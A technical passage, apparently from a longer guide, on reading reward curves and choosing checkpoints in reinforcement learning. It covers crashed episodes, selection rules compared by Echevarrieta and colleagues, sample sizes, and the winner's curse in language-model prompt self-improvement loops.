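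Training systems for language models often cannot wait for every answer to finish. In most rounds, *RollPacker* (2025) starts 25 percent more prompts than it needs, with 25 percent more answers for each prompt, and keeps the first to finish, which are 64 percent of the answers it starts. Prompts that take too long go into a separate long round, which runs occasionally and lets every answer finish. This keeps those prompts in training, but the reward curve then mixes two kinds of rounds. If long answers are more often wrong, the curve will dip at every long round even when the policy has not changed. An average over a whole cycle of short and long rounds would be safer to read.

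In asynchronous systems, the bias toward short answers appears mainly at the start of a run. Upstage prevents it by mixing lengths in every batch. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes a simpler remedy, discarding some of the short answers that return early. Limits on delay can bring the bias back later in the run. The mathematical analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) excludes systems that filter answers by completion time, because such filters can favour shorter answers.

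### Exploration, wrappers and changing tasks

The random actions that an agent takes to explore usually lower its training reward. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, the policy always prefers the correct one, and any random action makes the episode fail. With 10 percent random actions, the agent succeeds in 0.9²⁰ = 12 percent of episodes. Many training programs reduce exploration over time. At 1 percent, the same policy succeeds in 82 percent of episodes, so the reward curve rises steeply even though the policy hasn't improved.

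Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* page recommends a separate test environment and describes the training curve as a good proxy for the agent's performance, though an underestimate. It also suggests always taking the policy's preferred action during evaluation, which often improves the score. But that can be a mistake when the best policy is random. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock loses to an opponent who notices the pattern, so a policy that plays each move a third of the time is harder to exploit. According to Ray's documentation, switching exploration off can leave the evaluation without the optimal policy. It is sensible to evaluate the agent with the same degree of randomness it will have in use.

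Wrappers cause a different kind of error. A wrapper is a layer of code around the environment that changes what the agent sees, what rewards it receives or when its episodes end. The Atari settings in the forum post include two common ones. The first clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1, which helps training but can reverse the ranking of two agents. An agent that collects ten 10-point objects scores 100 in the game and 10 after clipping, while one that collects three 50-point objects scores 150 and 3.

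The second wrapper ends the episode when the agent loses a life. One game with three lives and 300 points then looks like three episodes with a mean of 100. Stable-Baselines3 solves both problems with a wrapper called Monitor, which records the original rewards and the real end of the game if the programmer applies it before the other wrappers. The evaluation environment should still have the same wrappers as the training environment, since some of them, such as a time limit, change the task.

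The mix of tasks can also change. Under a curriculum, the program chooses training tasks to suit the agent's current ability, often moving from easy to hard. Suppose an agent solves 90 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones. If 80 percent of its tasks are easy, its mean is 78 percent. Later it solves 95 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, but 80 percent of its tasks are now hard, so the mean falls to 51 percent. The curve has dropped even though the agent has improved on both kinds of task. To avoid this problem, *Evaluation* recommends periodically testing the agent on tasks drawn uniformly, ideally from a set kept out of training.

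Language-model training has a less obvious version of this. *AsyncWebRL* filters its training batches with a method called DAPO, which drops tasks on which all attempts got the same score, because they give the learner nothing to compare. Suppose a model always solves 40 tasks out of 100, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the remaining 20. Its success rate is 60 percent. After more training, the numbers are 70, 20 and 10, and the rate is 80 percent. The filter keeps only the tasks the model solves half the time, so the mean after filtering is 50 percent both times. The program should compute the mean before filtering.

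### Crashes and timeouts

An episode can also score zero because a machine failed, and this is a particular problem for coding agents. In the setup that *Sandman* (2026) describes, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains a copy of the code. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes, applies them in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. A crash in either sandbox leaves the episode without a valid result, but a program that doesn't check for crashes will record it as a failure by the agent.

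If a policy solves 60 percent of its tasks and 5 percent of episodes crash at random, the displayed rate is 57 percent. A constant crash rate would lower all checkpoints' scores in much the same way. But crash rates vary with machine load and memory limits, so a checkpoint can lose a comparison because more of its episodes crashed.

False zeros also harm training. Many of these systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes several attempts at each task and compares each reward with the group's mean. Suppose three of four attempts succeed and score 1, while the fourth, equally good, crashes and scores 0. The fourth is then 0.75 below the mean, so the update makes its actions less likely. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model, describes this problem: "Infrastructure failure was being learned as policy failure." The fix was to retry these attempts, mark any remaining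 failures with a number that no real reward can take, and leave the marked attempts out of both the group's statistics and the update.

Upstage also excludes such failures, which leaves some groups short of attempts. If more than half of a group's attempts are valid, the system duplicates some of them to restore the group's size. Otherwise, it discards the group. A reward curve should use the episodes from before this step, since copies add no evidence.

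Timeouts are harder to classify than crashes, because either the agent or the server may have been slow. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards episodes with explicit sandbox errors but simply ends long tasks at a fixed time limit. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) sorts failures by cause. A timeout counts as a failure if the agent wrote an infinite loop, but the episode is excluded if the server reports that it was at fault. Misattributing an agent's fault to the server raises the mean reward, and the reverse mistake lowers it. The paper gives no exclusion rate because the program did not log one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

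Dropping crashed runs can inflate the success rate, even when the crashes are correctly identified. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on computing resources. Under the strictest limits, 5.8 percent of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the resources cut this to 2.1 percent, but the success rate changed by no more than noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Dropping those tasks would have made the model look better than it was.

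A simple way to handle crashed episodes is to calculate the success rate twice, counting them all as failures and then all as successes. If 57 of 100 episodes succeed, 37 fail and 6 crash, the success rate without crashes would have been between 57 and 63 percent. Dropping the crashed episodes gives 57/94, or 61 percent. If another checkpoint scored 60 percent with no crashes, we can't tell from these data which one did better, and the six episodes need to be rerun.

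Resource limits can also change the task itself. When Anthropic removed the limits, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the success rate rose by almost 4, because the agent could install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. The strictest and loosest setups differed by 6 points, twice the lead of checkpoint 400 over checkpoint 500 in the coding example at the start. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, giving the agent five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points. The effect depends heavily on the tasks, but two checkpoints being compared should always run under the same limits. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

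### A checklist for reading a reward curve

1. Look up how many episodes the mean covers and how many updates they span. After a sharp change, wait for a full window of new episodes.
2. If the curve is flat, check that the number of finished episodes is still growing.
3. Plot episode length beside reward. For evaluations, check that each environment played a fixed number of episodes.
4. Compare the exploration rate and the mix of tasks at the two points of interest.
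5. Make sure that the totals come from unmodified rewards and complete games.
6. Count crashes, timeouts and excluded episodes, and see whether the ranking survives if all of them were failures or all were successes.
7. Before keeping a checkpoint, confirm which weights earned its score.

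## Last, best in training, or best in separate evaluation

A training run produces a series of policies, and a selection rule determines which one to keep. Most training programs keep the last policy, the one with the best training reward, or the one with the best evaluation reward. Users often get one of these rules without choosing it, because it is their library's default.

### The three rules

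Suppose a run produces the policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N. Let Lᵢ be the training reward in the log at policy πᵢ, which is the mean over the K most recent training episodes. Let Eᵢ be the evaluation reward, the mean over K separate episodes that πᵢ plays itself. Echevarrieta and colleagues define the rules in roughly this form:

- Last checkpoint: keep π_N.
- Best training reward: keep the πᵢ with the highest Lᵢ, for i = 0, 1, 2, …, N.
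- Best evaluation reward: keep the πᵢ with the highest Eᵢ, for i = 0, p, 2p, …, where p is the number of updates between evaluations.

Suppose three successive checkpoints have expected episode rewards of 80, 100 and 70. The training reward lags behind the policy, so the logged values are 60, 85 and 90. Separate evaluation gives 82, 96 and 73. The second checkpoint, with an expected reward of 100, has the highest evaluation reward. Taking either the last checkpoint or the one with the highest training reward would select the third, whose expected reward is 70.

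To keep the policy with the best training or evaluation reward, the program only has to store one extra copy of the policy and that copy's score. It replaces both when a newer policy scores higher. If the scores tie, it keeps the earlier checkpoint.

Keeping the last checkpoint requires no extra storage or episodes. Keeping the one with the best training reward takes a little storage but no extra episodes, since the rewards are already in the log. Separate evaluation takes the most computing time, because the agent has to play episodes that it doesn't learn from, and training usually waits for them to finish. TorchRL, another reinforcement learning library, can run these episodes in the background or on a second GPU, as its *Evaluation* page explains. As with RLlib's parallel evaluation, the program must then save the weights it tested, not the newest ones.

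### What the libraries keep

By default, Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy. Its *Callbacks* page describes two ways to save earlier ones. CheckpointCallback saves a copy at regular intervals. EvalCallback periodically runs separate episodes and saves the policy with the highest mean reward, but only if the user specifies a folder for it. Unless the user changes the settings, it runs 5 episodes after every 10,000 calls to the callback, and the policy always takes its preferred action.

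Each call moves every parallel environment forward one step. With eight environments, evaluating every 10,000 calls means evaluating every 80,000 steps, so a run of a million steps gets 12 evaluations instead of the 100 a user might expect. Dividing the interval by the number of environments fixes this. Another problem can arise when a normalising wrapper rescales an agent's inputs using running statistics. CheckpointCallback saves those statistics only on request, and without them a reloaded policy may receive inputs on the wrong scale.

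Sample Factory (a library for fast training on games) and RL Games (common in robot simulation) both keep the policy with the best mean reward over recent training episodes. The file name often includes this score. For example, *sample_factory_BallChase*, a trained agent that the user edbeeching shared online, has a checkpoint whose name starts with "best" and ends with a reward of 2265.172.

File names in RL Games are easy to misread. According to the Nvidia forum thread *How can I specify a saved "best rewards" model in inference?*, the file named only after the task holds the best checkpoint. The documented command for continuing training loads that file, so training resumes from the best policy rather than from where it stopped. Other file names start with "last" and include a reward and, after "ep", a number. The thread *Which is the unit of “save_best_after” in “*** PPO.yaml”, “iteration”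 or “episode”?* establishes that "ep" means epoch, a round of training, not episode.

RLlib users often leave saving to Ray Tune, Ray's experiment manager. According to Ray's documentation, Tune keeps every checkpoint it saves unless the user sets a maximum number. It then keeps the most recent ones, unless the user also names a score to rank them by. The usual score is `episode_reward_mean`, which in RLlib is the training reward, so Tune keeps the saved checkpoints with the best training reward. If the user names an evaluation score instead, Tune keeps those that did best in separate evaluation.

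The settings do not always have the intended effect. In *Saving best checkpoint*, a user asked for the five checkpoints with the highest mean reward but got the first five and the last. The cause is unclear from the thread. In *Which attributes can be used in `checkpoint_score_attr` when using `tune.run`*, another user specified a score for ranking checkpoints but found none saved. That user hadn't set a saving interval, and Tune's default of 0 turns off periodic saving. Doing a short trial run and checking the checkpoint folder would catch both problems.

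For language models, OpenRLHF's *Checkpointing* describes a library that always saves the final model. It can also keep a separate best checkpoint, chosen by its score on evaluation questions, but only if the user supplies the questions and an evaluation interval.

### Measuring what a rule loses

To find out how much the choice of rule matters, Echevarrieta and colleagues trained agents with PPO in seven simulated control environments. Two are simple two-dimensional worlds, one where the agent lands a spacecraft and one where it walks on two legs. The other five, which include Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, use a more detailed physics simulator. The researchers did 30 runs in each environment, 210 in total, with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

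The researchers then scored every policy that each run passed through, not only the ones a user would have saved. Each policy played from the same 500 starting states, which makes the scores precise and easy to compare. Using these scores, they could check at any point in a run how close each rule's choice came to the best policy so far, which they measured in three ways.

Degradation describes the run itself. It is the drop from the best policy to the last, relative to the gap between the best policy and the average one:

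degradation = (best − last) / (best − min(last, mean))

Suppose the best policy so far earns a reward of 100, the last earns 70, and the mean over all policies is 40. Degradation is the drop from the best to the last divided by the gap between the best and the mean, which here is 30/60 = 0.5. It is 0 if the last policy is the best, and 1 if the last policy is at or below the mean.

Accuracy describes the choice. It is the selected policy's position between the worst policy of the run and the best:

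accuracy = (selected − minimum) / (best − minimum)

If the worst policy earned 10 and the rule selects one that earns 90, accuracy is 80/90 = 0.89. Keeping the last policy would give 60/90 = 0.67.

The researchers apply a stricter version of this test to separate evaluation. To account for the training time lost to evaluation, they compare the selected policy with the best one that training could have reached with that extra time. If that policy would have earned 110, accuracy falls to 80/100 = 0.8.

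Efficiency is the share of the run that was necessary to reach the selected policy's level:

efficiency = first update with a policy at least as good as the selected one / total updates

If the run had 100 updates and a policy first earned 90 at update 80, selecting that policy gives an efficiency of 0.8. If the last policy earned 70 and a policy first reached 70 at update 50, keeping the last policy gives 0.5, because half the training would have been enough. Low efficiency doesn't always mean a bad choice, because a rule that selects the best policy still has low efficiency if that policy appeared early and training continued long afterwards.

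### What the comparison found

After every update, Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the policies each rule would return if training stopped there. Choosing by separate evaluation gave a better policy than taking the last checkpoint in about 66 percent of comparisons, and beat choosing by best training reward about as often. About 8 percent were ties, so separate evaluation gave a worse policy in roughly a quarter of cases.

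The result depends on how far the last policy's performance had fallen. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that the first-named rule won.

| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evaluation against last checkpoint | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Separate evaluation against best training reward | 75 | 88 | 92 |
| Best training reward against last checkpoint | 44 | 61 | 80 |

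The rise to 100 percent in the top row partly follows from how degradation is measured. High degradation means the last policy is far worse than the best one, so almost any sensible earlier choice will beat it. The middle row is better evidence for separate evaluation, because selecting by best training reward could also have picked an earlier policy, yet it still lost most of the time.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best training reward helped surprisingly little. At low degradation, it did worse than taking the last checkpoint more often than it did better, and the two tied in 31 percent of all comparisons. Echevarrieta and colleagues suggest that the training episodes overestimate performance because the same data also produced the update. Logged reward is also averaged over older policies, which makes its peak arrive late and would have a similar effect.

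The number of wins doesn't show how much better the winner was. To measure that, the researchers split each run into an early phase, a phase of improvement and a phase in which performance had levelled off, giving 21 cases across seven environments. Median accuracy was above 0.75 in 20 of these cases for the last checkpoint, 20 for the checkpoint with the best training reward, and all 21 for the checkpoint chosen by separate evaluation. The exception was the early phase of Ant, where the median fell below 0.25. On this measure, keeping the last checkpoint usually gives most of the performance available from the run.

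But 0.75 is a lenient threshold. In the example above, where the worst policy earned 10 and the best 100, a policy with an accuracy of 0.75 earns 77.5. The worst policy in a run has usually learned hardly anything, which stretches the scale and makes the differences among good policies look small. A median also doesn't show how low the accuracy is in the bad cases, and someone with a single run may have one of those.

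Echevarrieta and colleagues also conclude from the small number of ties that separate evaluation tends to win by a larger margin. That doesn't follow, since a rule can avoid ties and still win by very little. Judging by the accuracy figures, many of the wins were probably small.

The rules differed more clearly in efficiency. Median efficiency reached 0.75 in 6 of the 21 cases for the last checkpoint, 12 for best training reward and 19 for separate evaluation. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers made the runs 50 percent longer than the default so that performance would level off. In Hopper, performance levelled off after an average of 31 percent of the run.

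Median degradation varied widely between environments. It was 0.02 for the spacecraft and 0.10 for the simple two-legged walker, but 0.30 for Ant, 0.32 for HalfCheetah and 0.44 for Walker2d. The last checkpoint was already a good choice for the spacecraft.

A preliminary experiment used successive halving to choose among runs. This method starts many runs, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. It used more of its budget on poor runs when it judged each run by its last checkpoint or best training reward than when it used separate evaluation. In Walker2d, the median accuracy of the final choice was below 0.75 with either of the first two rules and close to 1 with separate evaluation. Well before training ends, a bad selection rule can therefore cancel the run that would have produced the best policy.

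### How far to trust the comparison

All 210 runs used PPO, which learns only from fresh data. Performance may rise and fall differently with other algorithms. Some reuse old data for many updates, so they produce more policies for the same amount of play, and a fixed evaluation budget covers a smaller share of those policies. The study also includes no language models. Echevarrieta and colleagues argue that their conclusions depend on degradation and not on the algorithm that causes it, so a different kind of run with similar degradation should give similar results. Their argument is reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

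The researchers also tuned the selection rules on the same environments they used to compare them. For separate evaluation, they tried 24 combinations of episode number and time budget and kept the most accurate overall. For best training reward, they tried six window lengths, which made little difference, so separate evaluation had more room to benefit from tuning. Its advantage at high degradation is too large for tuning to explain, but its advantage at low degradation might shrink on new environments.

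The win counts compare the rules after the same number of updates, so unlike the accuracy measure, they don't account for the extra time separate evaluation takes. Neighbouring stopping points also share almost their whole history, so thousands of comparisons provide much less information than thousands of separate runs would.

The researchers switched off input normalisation in every environment to keep conditions equal, which may have made the runs less stable than usual. The library's tuned settings normalise the agent's inputs in only some environments, and according to Stable-Baselines3, normalisation is critical for PPO on this kind of task. If the runs were less stable as a result, the study overstates what an ordinary user would lose by keeping the last checkpoint.

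### Evaluating often or evaluating precisely

When evaluation time is fixed, testing more policies leaves fewer episodes for each. Suppose one update, including the play that supplies its data, takes as long as 25 evaluation episodes. Spending an extra 20 percent of the training time on evaluation then allows 5 episodes per update. The program can test every policy with 5 episodes, every fifth policy with 25, or every twentieth with 100.

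If the agent stays at its best level for only ten updates, testing every policy gives ten chances to notice, and testing every fifth gives two. Testing every twentieth misses the whole period half the time, even if each test uses 100 episodes for a precise estimate.

Echevarrieta and colleagues found that frequent testing worked better. They tried between 5 and 500 episodes per evaluation, with evaluation budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the training budget. The best setting was 5 episodes at 20 percent. With more episodes per evaluation, the budget covered fewer policies and the rule missed good ones. But 5 was the smallest number of episodes they tried and 20 percent the largest budget, so the optimum may lie outside that range.

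Five episodes were enough partly because they ranked the policies fairly well. The researchers compared the ranking from 5 episodes with the ranking from 500, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the environment, and between 0.93 and 0.99 with 25 episodes. But these figures cover whole runs, which include policies that are easy to tell apart, such as a trained walker and one that falls over at once. Ranking the last twenty policies of a run, which may all be similar, takes far more episodes.

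The study also used the same five starting states for every evaluation in a run, so no policy got easier starts than another. By default, Stable-Baselines3 draws new starting states each time, which adds noise to the comparison. The Stable-Baselines3 advice to use 5 to 20 episodes per evaluation is sensible for tracking progress, but the same five episodes may be a poor basis for the final choice of checkpoint.

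Very small samples are especially risky when an episode can only succeed or fail. Five such episodes allow only six possible scores, and a checkpoint that succeeds in all five is never replaced, because later ones can only tie with it. A policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time gets a perfect score in 0.6⁵ = 8 percent of evaluations. Over 30 evaluations of such a policy, there is a 91 percent chance of at least one perfect score. The program would then keep a mediocre checkpoint even if a later one succeeded every time. Using more episodes, or harder tasks on which perfect scores are rare, reduces the problem.

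It is also hard to predict what an evaluation will cost. A walker that falls early is cheap to evaluate, so the price goes up as the agent improves. In HalfCheetah it stays about the same. With fixed intervals, evaluation often cost more than 20 percent of training in the five more detailed environments. Echevarrieta and colleagues therefore let the budget set the schedule. After each round of play, the program evaluates the current policy only if

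(evaluation time so far + estimated time for the next evaluation) / training time so far ≤ 0.2

After 1,000 seconds of training and 180 seconds of evaluation, an evaluation that should take 15 seconds can go ahead, because 195/1,000 is below the limit of 0.2, but one that should take 25 seconds has to wait. The program bases its estimate on the longest evaluation episode so far, so it tends to overestimate and wait. Under this rule it tested almost every policy in the two simple environments and tested less often elsewhere. The library's default interval would have skipped most policies in the simple environments and missed some of the best, although the limit left time to test them all.

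Evaluation can also stop early once a candidate can no longer beat the current checkpoint. Echevarrieta and colleagues mention TD7, an earlier algorithm that judges a policy by its worst episode. As soon as one episode scores below the current checkpoint's worst, the remaining episodes are unnecessary because they can't raise the candidate's minimum. They could raise a mean, so ruling out a candidate early by its mean would require knowing the highest possible reward.

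### How often to save, and when the last checkpoint is enough

It makes sense to save checkpoints more often than to evaluate them during training. Saving takes disk space and evaluating takes computing time, but the evaluation episodes can run after training has ended, as long as the policy was saved.

Small networks give little reason to limit the number of saved checkpoints. The BallChase checkpoint takes 3.33 megabytes, so a thousand need about 3.3 gigabytes. A language model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes per copy at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand copies need 64 terabytes. Resuming training requires further data, such as the optimiser's internal state. OpenRLHF has an option to save only the finished model at each checkpoint, which saves space but prevents training from resuming there. It can also cap the number of checkpoints by deleting the oldest, so a checkpoint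 from an early peak is lost unless the program tracks the best one separately.

A pilot run is the best guide to how often to save checkpoints. A reasonable start is to save one every 1 percent of the run, evaluate each one over 5 to 20 episodes, and plot the scores. If scores stay high across several consecutive checkpoints, the interval is short enough. If isolated high scores appear between low ones, either the policy is changing a lot between saves or the scores are noisy. Evaluating those checkpoints again with more episodes will show which.

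The pilot also gives a rough estimate of degradation. If the best score is 100, the mean 40 and the last 97, degradation is (100 − 97)/(100 − 40) = 0.05, and the last checkpoint is probably good enough. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the true degradation may be lower. One run isn't enough to judge by, because only some seeds collapse. If several runs end near their best level, regular evaluation adds little. In the study, when degradation was low, separate evaluation picked a worse checkpoint than the last one in about a third of the untied comparisons.

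The last checkpoint is also a better choice when a run stops while the agent is still improving steadily. At low degradation, separate evaluation won 56 percent of the untied comparisons while the agent was improving and 81 percent after performance had levelled off. During improvement, the newest policy is often the best, and the program may not have tested it yet. Once progress stops, any of many earlier policies may be better than the last one, and a run that continues has more time to collapse, like the language-model run that declined after step 280.

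Another option is to stop training when the evaluation score stops improving, rather than choose a checkpoint afterwards. Stable-Baselines3 can end a run after a set number of evaluations without a new best score, and its documentation recommends this for runs with well-behaved learning curves. With five episodes per evaluation, a policy can get a high score by luck. Better policies may then fail to beat that score, and the run ends too soon. This is less likely if the count starts only after a minimum number of evaluations and the run is then allowed many evaluations without improvement.

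Where degradation is moderate or unknown, the study's 20 percent is a reasonable first budget for evaluation. The few highest-scoring checkpoints are worth keeping, not just the top one. The last checkpoint is always worth keeping too, both as a candidate and as the place to resume training. These candidates can then run for many more episodes under the same conditions before anyone chooses between them.

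## How many episodes to run, and why the winner's score is too high

Choosing among a few promising checkpoints takes more episodes than most people expect. The mean reward over a handful of episodes can be far from a policy's expected reward, and the highest of several such means is usually too high, even if each mean is an unbiased estimate.

### The error in one checkpoint's mean

If a policy's episode rewards have a standard deviation of s, the mean of n independent episodes has a standard error of

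SE = s / √n

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured mean and the expected reward. If episode rewards have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 9.5 after 10 episodes and 3 after 100. Halving it takes four times as many episodes.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the success rate p determines the standard deviation, and the formula becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

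An agent that solves 60 percent of 150 tasks, attempting each once, has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04, or 4 points. Many selection sets are smaller. *Credit Where It Matters* used 54 to 65 tasks to choose its checkpoints, depending on the model and the training data. With one attempt per task, a success rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so the checkpoints it chose may not have been the best.

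A confidence interval turns the standard error (SE) into a range. Patterson and colleagues give the usual formula, the mean plus or minus t × SE, where t depends on the sample size. For 95 percent confidence, t is 4.3 with 3 measurements, 2.26 with 10 and 1.96 with 1,000. If ten episodes have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, the interval runs from 79 to 121.

The formula assumes that the rewards are roughly normally distributed, and it can fail badly when disasters are rare. Suppose a walking robot earns 100 in 95 percent of its episodes and falls immediately in the rest, earning 0. Its expected reward is 95, but ten episodes have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no fall, in which case the measured mean is 100 and the standard error is zero. It takes 59 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall.

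Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for data that may not be normal. The bootstrap draws n rewards at random from the n measured ones, allowing repeats, and computes their mean. It repeats this about 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the means. This handles lopsided data better, but it can't add outcomes missing from the sample, such as a fall when the agent didn't fall in any of the ten measured episodes.

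### Ranking two checkpoints

The difference between two checkpoints' mean rewards includes the sampling errors of both means. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each mean. With a standard deviation of 30 and 10 episodes per checkpoint, it is 13.4 points. If one checkpoint's true mean is 5 points higher than the other's, the worse checkpoint will still score higher about 35 percent of the time.

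In the coding example at the start, checkpoint 400 passed 65 percent of its episodes and checkpoint 500 passed 62 percent. If each percentage came from 150 episodes, the standard error of the difference would be 5.6 points, and two equally good checkpoints would differ by 3 points or more in over half of such comparisons. Each checkpoint would need about 2,000 episodes before a 3-point gap fell outside the usual 95 percent range.

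Giving both checkpoints the same starting states reduces the number of episodes needed. Some starting states are hard for any policy, and if both checkpoints face the same ones, the effect of that difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the starting state accounts for half of the variance in reward and affects both checkpoints equally. The table shows how often the worse checkpoint would then score higher, again with a true difference of 5 and a standard deviation of 30.

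| Episodes per checkpoint | Different starting states | Same starting states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 30% |
| 50 | 20% | 12% |
| 100 | 12% | 5% |
| 200 | 5% | 1% |

Here, sharing the starting states helps as much as doubling the number of episodes. It helps less when most of the randomness comes from the policy's own choices or from events later in the episode.

When two checkpoints try the same pass/fail tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose the two coding checkpoints try the same 200 tasks. Checkpoint 400 solves 18 that checkpoint 500 fails, and checkpoint 500 solves 12 that checkpoint 400 fails. The difference is still 3 points, but its standard error falls from 4.8 points to 2.7. The lead could still easily be luck, because 30 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 about 36 percent of the time.

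Sharing starting states between checkpoints requires careful seeding. Patterson and colleagues warn against using one global seed for the whole program, because two agents may draw different amounts of random numbers and then start in different states. They recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. When comparing checkpoints, it is safest to give each episode its own environment seed, so that the length of one episode can't change where the next one starts.

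### Why the best reading is too high

Suppose two checkpoints both have an expected reward of 100, and each measurement is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one measurement is 110, and in the fourth both are 90. The higher measurement therefore averages (3 × 110 + 90)/4 = 105. Neither measurement is biased, but picking the higher one favours whichever checkpoint was lucky, an effect called the winner's curse.

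To generalise this, write the reading of checkpoint k as Xₖ = μₖ + εₖ, where μₖ is its expected reward and εₖ is the measurement error, which averages zero. If K checkpoints all have the same expected reward μ, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best reading averages

E[max Xₖ] = μ + κ × SE

where κ is the average of the largest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.03 for 4, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

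If 20 checkpoints all have a true mean reward of 100 and a per-episode standard deviation of 30, the highest measured mean will therefore be about 100 + 1.87 × 9.5 = 118 with 10 episodes each, and about 106 with 100 episodes each. Going from 20 to 100 checkpoints increases this overestimate by only a third, while running four times as many episodes halves it.

When the true means differ, the winner's error is still no larger than the largest error in the group, because the winner is a member of the group. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, use this fact to derive a limit that doesn't require independent errors. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true mean by at most

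s√(2 ln K)

where s is now the scale of the error in each reading, and the errors must not have heavier tails than a normal distribution. For the twenty checkpoints with 10 episodes each, the limit is 23 points, somewhat above the 18 calculated for equal means.

The winner's curse also makes ordinary confidence intervals misleading. With twenty equally good checkpoints, the winner's 95 percent interval misses its true mean about 40 percent of the time, almost always by being too high. Each checkpoint has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring so high that its whole interval lies above its true mean, so the chance that none of the twenty does is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 percent.

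A simple correction is to widen every interval until all twenty are likely to contain their checkpoints' true average scores. With 10 episodes each, the winner's interval grows from ±19 points to ±29. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a less conservative method. It concentrates the correction on candidates that could plausibly have won, since the bias is worst when there are many close competitors. If one candidate is far ahead, the result approaches the ordinary interval. This is useful when running more episodes is impractical, for instance because they need a physical robot. The correction makes the stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't change which checkpoint is chosen.

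### When some checkpoints really are better

Twenty equally good checkpoints are the worst case for the reported score, but the choice among them doesn't matter. A more realistic assumption is that their expected rewards vary too. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 5. With 10 episodes each, the readings have a variance of 5² + 9.5², or about 115, of which 25 comes from real differences. So on average only 25/115, or 22 percent, of a checkpoint's measured lead over the group is real. In general,

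expected true lead = measured lead × V / (V + SE²)

where V is the variance of the true means.

| | 10 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the readings | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| Winner's reading, above the group average | 20 | 11 |
| Share of that lead that is real | 22% | 74% |
| Winner's expected reward, above the group average | 4 | 8 |

The best of the twenty checkpoints by true performance would be about 9 points above average. With ten episodes per checkpoint, the winner is better than a random pick but captures less than half of that gain, and its score is far higher than the true performance of any of the twenty. A hundred episodes per checkpoint capture most of the gain. A thousand would add only about one more point, which is rarely worth 18,000 extra episodes.

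Subtracting SE² from the variance of the readings gives an estimate of V, but a very rough one. If the variance of twenty readings averages 115, it can easily come out 35 higher or lower in any one sample, so the estimate of V could be anything from 0 to 60. Leaving out checkpoints from a collapsed stretch of training also helps, because they make V large, and the small differences among the good checkpoints would then look mostly real.

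### Choosing again and again on the same tasks

A program that keeps the best checkpoint so far decides after every evaluation whether to replace it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured what happens when such decisions are repeated on the same tasks. They selected prompts rather than model weights. A language model rewrote its own instruction for a task such as sorting questions into 50 categories, sorting bank customers' queries or solving school maths problems.

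In each round, the model received the current instruction and four examples of failures, then wrote four new versions. The program scored these on a fixed set of selection tasks, and the best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 tasks not used for selection. For the main study, they wrote down the hypotheses and design in advance and ran every setup with eight random seeds.

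With 16 selection tasks, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on the 600 others. With 256 selection tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank queries, the score on 16 selection tasks rose steadily, by 12.5 points in total, while accuracy on the other tasks did not improve.

Using more selection tasks sometimes led to better choices as well as less inflated scores. When the task was sorting questions, going from 16 selection tasks to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 points to 24.2 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 14.0 to 20.4 for one with 7 billion. On the maths problems, where no version of the method gained more than about 3 points, the larger set made no clear difference.

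Accepting a change only when it scores higher adds to the bias, especially when most changes are harmful. Suppose a new version is really 10 points worse and the standard error of the difference is also 10. It will score higher 16 percent of the time, and when it does, it will appear about 5 points better on average. In separate runs, Hu and Tang measured every candidate on the 600 tasks and found that only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

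These runs also tested the formula for the real share of a lead. With 16 selection tasks, between 1 and 51 percent of the best rewrite's lead over its group was real, depending on the setup. The formula's predictions of that share were off by 6.4 percentage points on average. They tended to be too high when a few rewrites were disastrous, and collapsed checkpoints cause the same problem.

A natural remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules:

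- A significance test accepted a change only if it beat the current version at the 5 percent level.
- Select-then-confirm chose the best version on half of the selection tasks and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.
- A Bayesian rule shrank each measured gain, using results from a pilot run, and accepted the change only if the shrunken gain was still positive.

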